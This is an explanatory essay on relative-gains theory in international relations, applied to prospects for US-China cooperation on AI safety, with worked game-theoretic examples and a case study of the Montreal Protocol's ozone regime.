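# International cooperation on AI safety when states fear others gaining more

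## Relative gains, absolute gains and what states bargain over in AI

International cooperation on AI safety means agreements between governments to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence through measures such as joint research and testing, warnings about accidents, rules for military use, and limits on development. Such an agreement can fail even if it would make every party safer, because one government expects a rival to gain more from it. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. They debated it in the 1980s in relation to trade and arms, and it is now relevant to relations between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

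In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended both an AI agreement with China and the US effort to stay ahead of it, and saw no conflict between them. He had just returned from a meeting in Shenzhen between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, and said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Asked how this fitted with winning the technology race, he answered "We must stay ahead". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes this line along with Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the military undertaking had "nothing to do with competition" and that the American lead was the best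 defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He had also met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to set up a dialogue in which each government can notify the other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Bessent's position is coherent as long as the safeguard doesn't change either side's standing in the race. A promise to keep a person involved in military decisions may constrain both armies about equally. The position is harder to defend when an agreement would change who is ahead, or by how much.

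An absolute gain is what a state gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement. A relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its rival. Suppose a shared testing programme gives the United States 10 units of benefit and China 20. Both have an absolute gain, but the United States has a relative loss of 10. A government that cares only about its own benefit would sign, but one that worries about what China might do with the extra 10 may refuse and stay less safe than it could have been.

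### Anarchy and the fear of cheating

States worry about such things because they live in what international relations scholars call anarchy. The term means that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them from each other, not that there is disorder. Charles Lipson, one of the writers whom Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) challenges, saw "the absence of reliable guarantees" as a major obstacle to concluding treaties at all.

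Lipson was one of the neoliberal institutionalists, whose best-known members included Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod. They accepted that anarchy makes cooperation hard, and thought the main obstacle was cheating. Their standard model was the prisoner's dilemma. In an AI version, two states have each promised to limit some dangerous kind of AI. If both keep the limit, each gets 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that state gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both break it and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

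A stag hunt looks similar but has different incentives. If both states cooperate, each gets 4. A state that plays safe gets 3 if the other cooperates and 2 if the other also plays safe, while a state that cooperates alone gets 0. A state whose partner cooperates therefore does better by cooperating too, since it gets 4 instead of 3. The only obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do, which reassurance can remove.

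Whether AI is more like a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends a good deal on what leaders believe. They are in something like a stag hunt if they think an uncontrolled system would ruin every country, including the one that built it, and in a prisoner's dilemma or worse if they think the winner of the race takes everything.

The institutionalists argued that states could remedy cheating through regimes, meaning the rules, procedures and bodies through which states cooperate on one issue. Under a regime the same governments meet year after year, so a state that cheats risks losing future cooperation as well as present goodwill. A regime can also organise verification, in which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement.

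### Grieco's formula

Grieco, a political scientist, thought that this account left out half of the problem. He was a realist, a school that sees survival and power as central to what states want. *Grieco* (2008), a blog summary of his article, traces the disagreement to the meaning of anarchy. Institutionalists took it to mean that nobody enforces treaties, while realists thought it also meant that nothing guarantees a state's protection from a neighbour that tries to destroy it. A partner that gains more from an honest bargain may later become an enemy and use the extra gains against the state. So a state can refuse an agreement even when it fully expects the other side to keep it.

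Grieco put this fear into a formula in 1988:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from the agreement and W is its rival's. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to a gap in its rival's favor. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. When k is zero, U equals V and only absolute gains count. As k grows very large, the gap far outweighs the state's own gain and the relationship approaches a zero-sum contest.

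If states A and B cooperate, A gains 4 and B gains 8. Without a deal, both gain 0. The agreement is worth 4 − k(8 − 4), or 4 − 4k, to A, where k is the weight A puts on the gap between B's gain and its own. This is above zero only if k is below 1. At k = 1.5 the agreement is worth −2 to A, so A rationally rejects it, even though it would gain 4.

B can still get A to join by offering a side payment, which may be money, technology or a concession. If B gives up 1, A has 5 and B has 7. A now values the agreement at 5 − 2k, so it joins at any k below 2.5. Each unit transferred takes one from B and adds one to A, which narrows the gap by two, so the range of k at which A joins widens quickly.

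| Side payment from B to A | A's gain | B's gain | A joins if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | no limit |

The last row matters most. If the two sides can move gains between them freely, there is always a split that A will accept, however much it fears B, and that leaves B better off than with no deal. On this formula, fear of a rival's gain should prevent an agreement only when the parties cannot even out the gains or cannot agree on how large they are. A six-month lead in a military technology is harder to split than money, which is one reason to expect more trouble over AI than over, say, tariffs.

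Nobody can directly observe k, the measure of how much a government fears others gaining more. Governments also have a motive to exaggerate it, because side payments go to the party that seems ready to leave. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing what an argument depends on than for predicting a negotiation. Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal later built models of when this fear is strong enough to matter.

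The formula can also turn one game into another. Grieco used an amended prisoner's dilemma in a companion article, *Realist Theory and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1988), but the effect is easier to see in the stag hunt above. A state that plays safe while its partner cooperates gets 3 and the partner gets 0, so with a sensitivity of k it values that outcome at 3 + 3k. Once k passes one third (a threshold specific to these payoffs), this is more than the 4 that joint cooperation offers, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that could have reassured each other now have a reason to cheat, only because each cares somewhat about gaining more than the other.

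Fear of cheating and fear of an unequal bargain still need different remedies. Perfect inspectors would end A's worry that B will cheat, but would leave the gains at 4 and 8. If a side payment evened out the gains, B could still cheat. To tell which fear is at work, one can ask whether the reluctant government would still refuse if it were certain the other side would comply.

### How a safety agreement could favour a rival

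It may seem odd that anyone could gain an advantage from safety. There are at least three ways in which it could happen.

Capability spillover is an improvement in what an AI system can do that comes as a by-product of safety work. Safety research tries to make systems do what their operators intend, and a system that does so reliably is also a better product and a better weapon. Suppose American researchers found a way to keep an AI agent within its instructions through several days of unsupervised work, and shared it. A Chinese developer that adopted the method would have a safer agent that it could also trust with longer jobs. The developer that is behind probably gains more from such an exchange, because the leader already had the method. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue for cooperation with China but reject the rule that states should share all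 safety work and compete on all capabilities, because the two are "deeply intertwined" in practice. They do not estimate the size of the spillover, which must vary a lot with the kind of work, since testing whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, for example, does not make the model more capable.

Disclosure can also help one state gain on another. Inspectors who check a limit on AI have to see something, perhaps data centres, training records or the model itself, and whatever lets them catch a cheat may also let them learn a secret. Inspection strict enough to work may therefore weaken the state that submits to it, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. American officials already distrust Chinese developers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused them of extracting capabilities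 from US models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

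These accusations come from one side, and they concern models that companies sell access to, which is very different from a treaty inspection. They are better evidence of what American negotiators would fear than of what inspectors would leak. China would have its own reasons to keep inspectors out. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres could tell him whether he is right.

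A limit can bind one side more than the other even when its text is the same for both. If states agree on a ceiling on how capable any model may be, the leader reaches it first and stops, while the follower continues until it draws level, so the follower gets the larger relative gain. A freeze on all development instead preserves the leader's lead and prevents the follower from catching up. Each government can therefore see some form of joint slowdown as a trap.

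Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed the leader's version of this worry. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". He is discussing a slowdown that China does not join, so the passage is little evidence of whether he would reject a mutual limit. It does show that the larger the lead, the more cautious the leader feels able to be. That is also an argument for widening the lead first, for example through export controls on chips, which a rival is unlikely to see as a step towards cooperation.

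### How far apart the two countries are

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the most recent overall comparison, from late November 2026. It uses the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmark tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 18 points, or 28 per cent, lower. Part of this gap comes from a recent change in the index's method, because Chinese models do slightly worse on the tests that Artificial Analysis added.

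For bargaining, a gap measured in months is more useful than one measured in points. The newest such figure, which the research organisation Epoch AI had produced by November 2026, covers only cyber capability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the level that the best closed models, whose parameters companies keep private, had reached six to seven months earlier. On general capability, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, but the data for that figure end in December 2025.

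Other measurements point to near parity. On 9 October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, down from about 9 per cent in May. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's AI Index had the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March and declared the gap "effectively closed".

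New American releases explain some of the difference between the 3 per cent gap in October and the 28 per cent gap in November, but most of it arises because the figures are percentages of different scores on different tests. A percentage of a test score has no fixed meaning, so a small gap on one test may take longer to close than a large gap on another.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers have seen the test questions. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. His analysis, described in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, predates the Chinese releases of summer 2026. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro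 was about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda, but the centre's estimate agrees with Tveit Ihle's. Private tests deserve more weight, and a gap of six to nine months seems the fairest estimate for late 2026.

Negotiators may not start from that reading. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had shrunk to two or three months, and a government that believes him will think it has a lot to lose from a freeze that would stop China just short of the front. In Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer, and she concluded from US policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If that is the US position, even an accurate measurement of the gap will not by itself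 make a shared limit acceptable.

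## When the fear of a rival's gain blocks agreement

A government can want the largest possible lead over a rival and still sign agreements with it. The United States has traded with China for decades, although the trade helped make China rich. A theory of relative gains therefore has to explain why states sign agreements as well as why they refuse them. Political scientists argued about this from 1979 until the late 1990s, and they made the most progress once some of them began asking what makes states care about relative gains instead of whether they care.

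### Whether repeated dealing helps

Kenneth Waltz set out the realist position in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that states that feel insecure must ask of any shared gain, "Who will gain more?" Even a large gain for both will not persuade them to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its added strength. Later summaries often leave out the condition that the states feel insecure.

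Grieco thought that states mainly want to stop others from getting ahead, and care less about getting ahead themselves. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* he expected k, the term in his formula for a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, higher in military matters than in commerce, and higher for a state in decline than for one on the rise. He also expected it to be higher when the rival can easily convert its gains into power or use them in some other dispute. Nobody can check k itself before a negotiation starts, but an outsider can check most of these conditions.

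Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), the main institutionalist work, argues that repeated dealing can sustain cooperation. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how. Two states that keep an agreed limit each get 3 a year. A state that breaks it gets 5 once, and then 1 a year if its partner never trusts it again. Keeping the limit is in a state's interest as long as it values each year's gain at least half as much as the gain of the year before.

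Institutions add to this in several ways, which *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) sets out in a review of Keohane's argument. They spread information about who is complying, give states a reputation to lose, define what counts as cheating, and bundle issues. Bundling matters most for relative gains, because a state that loses ground on one issue can be compensated on another.

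Repeated interaction over a long period discourages cheating, but it alone does little to fix an unequal bargain, because the gap in gains also has longer to grow. If A gains 4 a year from an agreement and B gains 8, the gap between them is 4 after one year and 40 after ten.

In 1995 Keohane and Martin, replying to the realist John Mearsheimer, wrote that institutionalists expect cooperation only where states have significant common interests. They also claimed that their theory could specify when realist propositions hold. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a blog post for students of political science, argues that this is unconvincing because listing useful things that institutions can do does not explain when they will succeed. The post makes the same objection to realists, who explain states' refusal to cooperate by anarchy, even though anarchy is constant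 and states refuse only some of the time.

### The cost of using force

A better explanation would rest on something that varies. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) proposed that the explanation lies in the constraints states face, above all the cost of using force. Each state in his model wants only to be as well off as possible and places no value on gaining more than others.

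The model has two states and two periods. In the first period each state chooses its trade policy without knowing the other's choice. It can open its market, impose a tariff or close its border. In the second period the states choose again, and they may also be able to attack. Some simple numbers (chosen here for illustration) show how it works:

- If both open their markets, each gets 3.
- If one imposes a tariff while the other stays open, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1.
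- If both impose tariffs, each gets 2.
- If either closes its border, trade stops and both get 0.

Suppose first that neither state can attack. In the second period there is no future cooperation left to protect, so both impose tariffs and get 2 each. A state that keeps its market open in the first period therefore ends with 3 + 2 = 5. A state that cheats by imposing a tariff in the first period gets 4, but its partner then closes the border and it gets nothing more. The threat to close is believable because once one side has closed its border, the other loses nothing by closing too. Since 5 is more than 4, both open their markets in the first period, which is Keohane's result.

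Suppose that a state can attack in the second period. Each side loses an amount f by fighting, and the winner takes the 4 that the two would otherwise have shared. Each has an even chance of winning if both gained equally in the first period, but if one gained 4 and the other 1, the richer state has bought enough arms to be sure of victory. A state that cheats in the first period and attacks in the second therefore ends with 4 + (4 − f), or 8 − f, which is more than the 5 it would get by honesty whenever f is below 3. The threat of a closed border then no longer deters cheating, because the cheater defeats its partner before the partner can punish it.

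Both states can foresee this, so when f is below 3 neither risks opening its market. Both impose tariffs in both periods, and each ends with 4 instead of 5. They do not go to war because an even chance of victory is worth only 2 − f, less than the 2 that each gets from peaceful trade. When f rises above 3, cooperation becomes possible again, although what each state wants has not changed.

The same thing can happen even if neither state cheats. Suppose both keep their markets open, and this enriches one so much more than the other that it would be sure to win a war. In the second period, that state could get 2 from trade or 4 − f from attacking, so it would attack if f were below 2. Its partner would foresee this and refuse to open its market. This is the refusal Grieco described, and it comes from states that care only about their own absolute gains.

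An observer would probably infer from that refusal that the state had a high k, which on Powell's account reverses cause and effect. Economists assume that a monopolist and a competitive firm both want profit, and explain their different behavior by the markets they face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws this comparison from Powell's article and adds that a state's concern for relative gains is an outcome to explain, whatever one assumes about its goals.

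Two periods and an all-or-nothing war are drastic simplifications, and real states have milder ways to exploit an advantage. Fearon's version of the problem includes economic extortion as well as military threats. A gap might therefore matter in more cases, because a state loses much less by imposing a trade embargo than by fighting a war.

The model also helps identify the source of the disagreement over AI. All-out war between the United States and China would be ruinous for both, because both have nuclear weapons. With f that high, each should be able to tolerate the other gaining more from a safety agreement. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" implies otherwise, since it assumes that the winner could exploit its lead without suffering such a war. Two officials with identical values can therefore reach opposite views of the same agreement if one expects AI to undermine nuclear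 deterrence and the other does not.

### The number of rivals

Powell's model has only two states. Duncan Snidal asked in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) what happens when there are more. In his formula, for states of equal size, the value of an agreement to state A is

U = A's gain − r × (average gain of all the other states)

The weight r runs from 0, for a state that cares only about absolute gains, to 1, for one that cares only about relative gains. With two states, this is Grieco's formula on a different scale, with r = k/(1 + k), so k = 1.5 corresponds to r = 0.6.

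When r is 1 and there are only two states, A values a deal at its own gain minus B's, and B values it at its own gain minus A's. The two values always add up to zero, so no deal can appeal to both states. This is the hardest possible case, and few writers think real states are in it. As the Open University's *China and the USA* points out, many realists hold only that relative gains weigh more heavily when a state faces a powerful and antagonistic rival. At any r below 1, some agreement is possible. For example, a deal that gives 4 to each side is worth 4(1 − r) to each, which is above zero.

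Adding states can make agreement possible even for governments that care only about relative gains. Suppose r is 1 and A and B make a deal from which nobody else benefits. With three states, the average that A compares itself with rises by only half of B's gain, and with ten states it rises by a ninth.

| Number of states | Weight A puts on B's gain | Value to A if both gain 4 | Value to A if A gains 4 and B gains 8 |
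|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

With ten states, A readily accepts a deal that gives B twice as much, because both pull ahead of the other eight. The fear of falling behind may even encourage cooperation. In the three-state case, if A and B each gain 4, the state left out values the result at −4, so it has a strong reason to ask to join.

This comfort mostly disappears when two states are much larger than the rest, because a large state has no reason to worry equally about nine others. Suppose that A gives B nine tenths of its attention and spreads the remaining tenth over the other eight. The deal that gives A 4 and B 8 is then worth 4 − (0.9 × 8), or −3.2, to A. That is close to the two-state figure of −4, so A behaves almost as if B were the only other state. If Washington and Beijing mainly watch each other in frontier AI, the presence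 of other governments will do little to ease their rivalry.

Snidal's result also depends on what kind of benefit the agreement produces. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, his model covers only two cooperating states and his conclusions fail for public goods, such as clean air, whose benefits nobody can keep to themselves. The formula shows why this objection is serious. If an agreement gives 4 to every state in the world, there are no outsiders for A to gain an advantage over, and the agreement's value to A is 4(1 − r) whether there are two states or 200.

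Much of AI safety looks like a public good in this sense, since an agreement that stopped an AI-designed epidemic would protect everyone. That need not block agreement, because 4(1 − r) is still above zero, but states would then disagree over who pays for the protection rather than who benefits from it. If A alone pays 2 for the protection and r is 0.6, the agreement is worth 4 − 2 − (0.6 × 4), or −0.4, to A. A would refuse to pay alone, even though it would gain 2 in absolute terms by doing so.

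### Hard bargaining that looks like fear

States sometimes quarrel over who gets more for reasons other than fear. Stephen Krasner made this point in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of how governments dealt with radio frequencies, satellites and broadcasting. An agreement is efficient if no party could do better without another doing worse. There are usually many efficient agreements, and Krasner found that governments fought mainly over which one to choose.

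Suppose the United States and China want a common test for dangerous AI models, and each prefers the test it designed. The American test is worth 5 to the United States and 3 to China, the Chinese test is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China, and having no common test is worth 1 to each. The only difficulty is choosing a test, because neither country has a reason to abandon it once they have chosen.

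Krasner thought that power settled such choices. Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even poor countries could disrupt others' broadcasts, and they used this leverage to win a better share of the radio spectrum. They had no such leverage over satellite photography, and the countries that owned the satellites photographed them without their consent.

Fearon accepted that bargaining matters but rejected Krasner's choice between bargaining problems and cheating problems. He argued that nearly every agreement involves both. In his model, states first have to settle on one of many possible deals and then enforce it. The model shows that a long future makes enforcement easier but bargaining harder.

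In the bargaining stage two states face two possible deals. One is worth x a year to the first state and the other is worth y, with x larger than y, and the second state prefers them in the opposite order. Each state holds out for the deal it likes better until one of them gives way. Holding out is costly, because going without an agreement costs the two states c₁ and c₂ a year. If neither gives way at once, the average wait is

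T = (x − y) / (d × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where d is the discount rate, the percentage by which a state marks down a gain for each year it has to wait. A low d means that the future matters a lot.

Then comes enforcement. A state that cheats gets a each year until its partner notices and retaliates, after which cooperation ends for good. It keeps a deal worth z a year to it only if

d × (time before the partner responds) ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

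where c is its own yearly cost of having no agreement. The side with the worse deal has a smaller z and is more tempted to cheat. An unequal agreement is therefore harder to enforce even between states that have no fear of each other's gains.

The table applies both formulas to one case. The better deal is worth 1 a year, and the worse deal is worth nothing except that it ends a yearly cost of 5. A state can make 20 a year by cheating.

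| Discount rate | Slowest response at which the deal still holds | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years |

Patient states can trust each other even with slower inspection, but they also take longer to agree because better terms would benefit them for longer. States have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect an agreement to last, so a two-year agreement on AI should be quicker to reach than a permanent one on the same terms.

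Fearon claimed only that a long future will sometimes produce a damaging stalemate where earlier theory predicted cooperation. Some versions of the game with many possible deals end in immediate agreement, and even in the two-deal version the states may settle at once.

In talks among many countries, the risk that the others might sign without it discourages a country from holding out. When talks with Britain stalled over the Single European Act of the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a separate free trade area. This risk doesn't deter a state whose participation is essential to the agreement, and a limit on frontier AI would need both the United States and China.

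Fearon gives two conditions for a real relative-gains problem. States must be unable to commit to not using their gains for extortion later, and unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance of bargaining power. He thought Grieco's side had never explained why such a division should be impossible. Grieco had answered in 1993 that states do receive unequal gains and could not plausibly bargain the problem away routinely. Many treaties fit that description, but it leaves open whether the imbalance frightened anyone. Fearon's conditions are the better test, partly because applying them requires the researcher to identify exactly what the parties could not divide.

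### The evidence from trade

The best-known tests of the theory come from trade. Grieco tested it himself in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990) by comparing how well the United States and the European Community cooperated in the 1980s under different codes from the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks of the 1970s. The codes dealt with obstacles to trade other than tariffs.

The codes Grieco compared all had the same two parties, years and parent institution, and both sides expected to go on trading indefinitely. If repeated dealing and institutions were enough for cooperation, all the codes should have worked about equally well. Some did work well, but those on government purchasing and technical standards ran into trouble, which Grieco traced to European worries that the Americans would gain more. He considered this a hard test for realism, because the parties were military allies arguing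 about commerce, and he concluded that realism had passed.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) compared three American disputes with Japan in the late 1980s, over satellites, fighter aircraft and high-definition television. He found that American officials worried about Japan's relative gain in all three disputes but responded differently. Washington pressed Japan hard to open its satellite market. It reopened an agreement to develop a fighter jointly, so that it could withhold some technology and secure work for American firms. It did little about television. Mastanduno attributed the difference to American institutions and a dislike of industrial policy.

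Of these cases, the fighter is the most similar to AI because it involved sharing military technology that might also help a commercial competitor. Fear of Japan's gain changed the terms, but the two countries still built the aircraft.

Fearon accepts that both studies show governments bargaining hard for relative advantage, but he denies that they show a relative-gains problem, because neither offers much evidence that officials feared military threats or economic extortion. He quotes Mastanduno's own statement that "The immediate concern was not military security, but economic well-being." An official who fears that American electronics firms will be poorer in twenty years fears an absolute loss. Both authors had counted such worries as support for the theory.

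Fearon's trade evidence fits hard bargaining better than fear of a rival's gains. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let repeated deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. A real deadline gives a government a reason to settle if it is holding out for better terms, but not if it fears what its partner will do with its gains, because the deadline doesn't make those gains less dangerous.

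Fearon's argument is more convincing on trade. The studies are good evidence that governments notice who gains more, but only weak evidence that they reject agreements because of it. The studies are also of allies. According to Powell, force was not a realistic option between the United States and Japan in 1989, so we can infer little from the absence of security fears there about two countries that plan for war with each other.

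### An explanation for every failure

The most damaging objection to the theory is that it can explain any outcome. A realist can say that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, was high whenever talks collapse and low whenever they succeed, and nobody can show otherwise. A gap is also easy to find afterwards, because almost any agreement gives one side more than the other by some measure.

Institutionalists can explain away any failure just as easily, by saying that the states had no common interest to begin with. Fearon notes that when governments missed an apparent chance to cooperate, scholars tended to give one of these two explanations. Both leave out the possibility that the governments were simply haggling.

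Defenders can reply that the theory makes predictions if researchers fix its conditions beforehand. Grieco's list of what raises k helps them do this. Powell helps more, because researchers can estimate the cost of using force without knowing how the talks ended. Fearon also asks for records showing that leaders feared a particular disadvantage would become a military or economic danger. The reply fails if researchers look for a worrying gap only after learning that a treaty failed, because that does not test the theory.

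The available cases are also biased. Fearon argues that governments bargain seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result, so a researcher who studies serious negotiations will find little fear of cheating. The same problem probably applies to relative gains. Governments may never start negotiating the agreements that would shift power the most, and a sample of treaties would then make the fear of a rival's gain look weaker than it is.

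A researcher who has ruled out the fear of cheating still needs to check two other explanations for a government's refusal. If the government would accept the same terms as a final offer, with no prospect of better ones, it is refusing in order to bargain. If it lost nothing by refusing, the agreement offered no mutual gain that fear could have blocked.

With those cases set aside, the theory predicts that a state will refuse an agreement that would benefit it under the following conditions:

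1. The rival would gain more, in a form that it could turn into military force or economic coercion.
2. The rival could use that advantage at a cost it would be willing to bear.
3. The parties cannot even out the gains, because they have nothing suitable to transfer or cannot agree on the size of the gap.
4. The state that fell behind could not recover its position later by leaving the agreement.
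5. Two states dominate the issue, and the agreement gives them little chance to gain on anyone else. This strengthens the fear, but the theory can predict refusal without it.

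## The ozone and climate treaties

A common claim is that environmental treaties are free of relative-gains concerns, because a damaged atmosphere harms everyone and no state can use a repaired one against its rivals. Two treaties provide a test of this claim. Every state has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, but the United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions.

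Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the scientists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, were drifting upwards and destroying this ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments thought the evidence too weak and refused to follow. Talks made little progress until 1985, when British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 more than sixty countries met in Montreal and agreed to limit CFCs.

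### Why nearly every state joined the Montreal Protocol

According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the treaty initially required parties to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze three halons, which are used to fight fires, from 1993. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the halving as a compromise between an American proposal to cut 95 per cent and a European proposal to freeze.

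The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, and the change binds all of them six months later without new ratification. States therefore joined a fairly modest agreement and made it stricter as they learned what it cost. By 1992 they had agreed that developed countries would phase out CFCs almost completely by the end of 1995.

The treaty also restricted trade with states outside it. From 1990 parties could not import the main CFCs and halons from those states, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. A later ban covered imported products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty also raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, which would have affected much of the electronics industry. The parties gave up that idea in 1993 because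 detecting the traces would have cost too much.

By then the threat had probably influenced South Korea. It was on course to make all the CFCs it needed, and it expected the switch to other chemicals to cost much more than any aid it would receive. But it had exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty put its access to American and European markets at risk. It joined in 1992. The OECD calls Korea perhaps the most important example of the trade rules' effect, but notes that Korea also had other reasons to join, including technical help.

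Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has long argued that the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten equal countries, and that giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and benefits each of the ten, itself included, by 1. If all ten act, each gains 10 at a cost of 5. But however many others act, a country's own action costs it 5 and brings it only 1, so each prefers to leave the work to the rest, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that a country loses 1 for every country it cannot trade with.

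| Other countries that have joined | No trade ban: value of joining | No trade ban: value of staying out | Trade ban: value of joining | Trade ban: value of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Without the ban, staying out is always worth 4 more than joining. With it, a country does better to join once seven others have done so, and the advantage grows with each further member. The ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which no country wants to join first but none wants to leave once all have joined. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an Institute of Directors reprint of an article by Barrett and others, describes this as a positive feedback that starts once participation passes a threshold. A trade ban also discourages leakage, the movement of production from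 countries with limits to countries without them.

The treaty still had to attract enough members to reach the threshold. Developing countries had caused little of the damage, and India and China pointed out that nations with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 per cent of CFCs. The treaty therefore gave developing countries ten more years to make each cut if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per head. They could increase their use in the meantime, up to a limit.

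Even with the delay, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, and India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. Both had huge home markets, so the threat of losing exports probably worried them less than it worried Korea. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for 1991–93 and assessed another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. By 1997 they had agreed a further $1.05 billion for the years to 1999.

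These were side payments, and developed and developing countries shared control of them. Each group held seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, and any decision put to a vote needed the support of two thirds of each group. Technology was harder to share than money. Developing countries wanted it on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but the richer countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions".

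Chemical firms could also sell substitutes for CFCs. In October 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it could sell alternatives to the main CFCs in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. A treaty provided those incentives by guaranteeing that customers everywhere would need the alternatives. Many CFC users found cheaper solutions of their own, although American industries had uniformly argued before the treaty that no affordable alternatives existed. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its circuit board production so that the boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year.

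### The effect on the ozone layer

CFC use fell quickly where the early deadlines applied. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons fell by 88 per cent in the European Union and by practically 100 per cent in the United States. It nearly doubled in China over the same period, as the delay allowed. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

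The chemicals last for decades, so the atmosphere has responded more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances in the stratosphere over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next full report is due on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable posted by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency.

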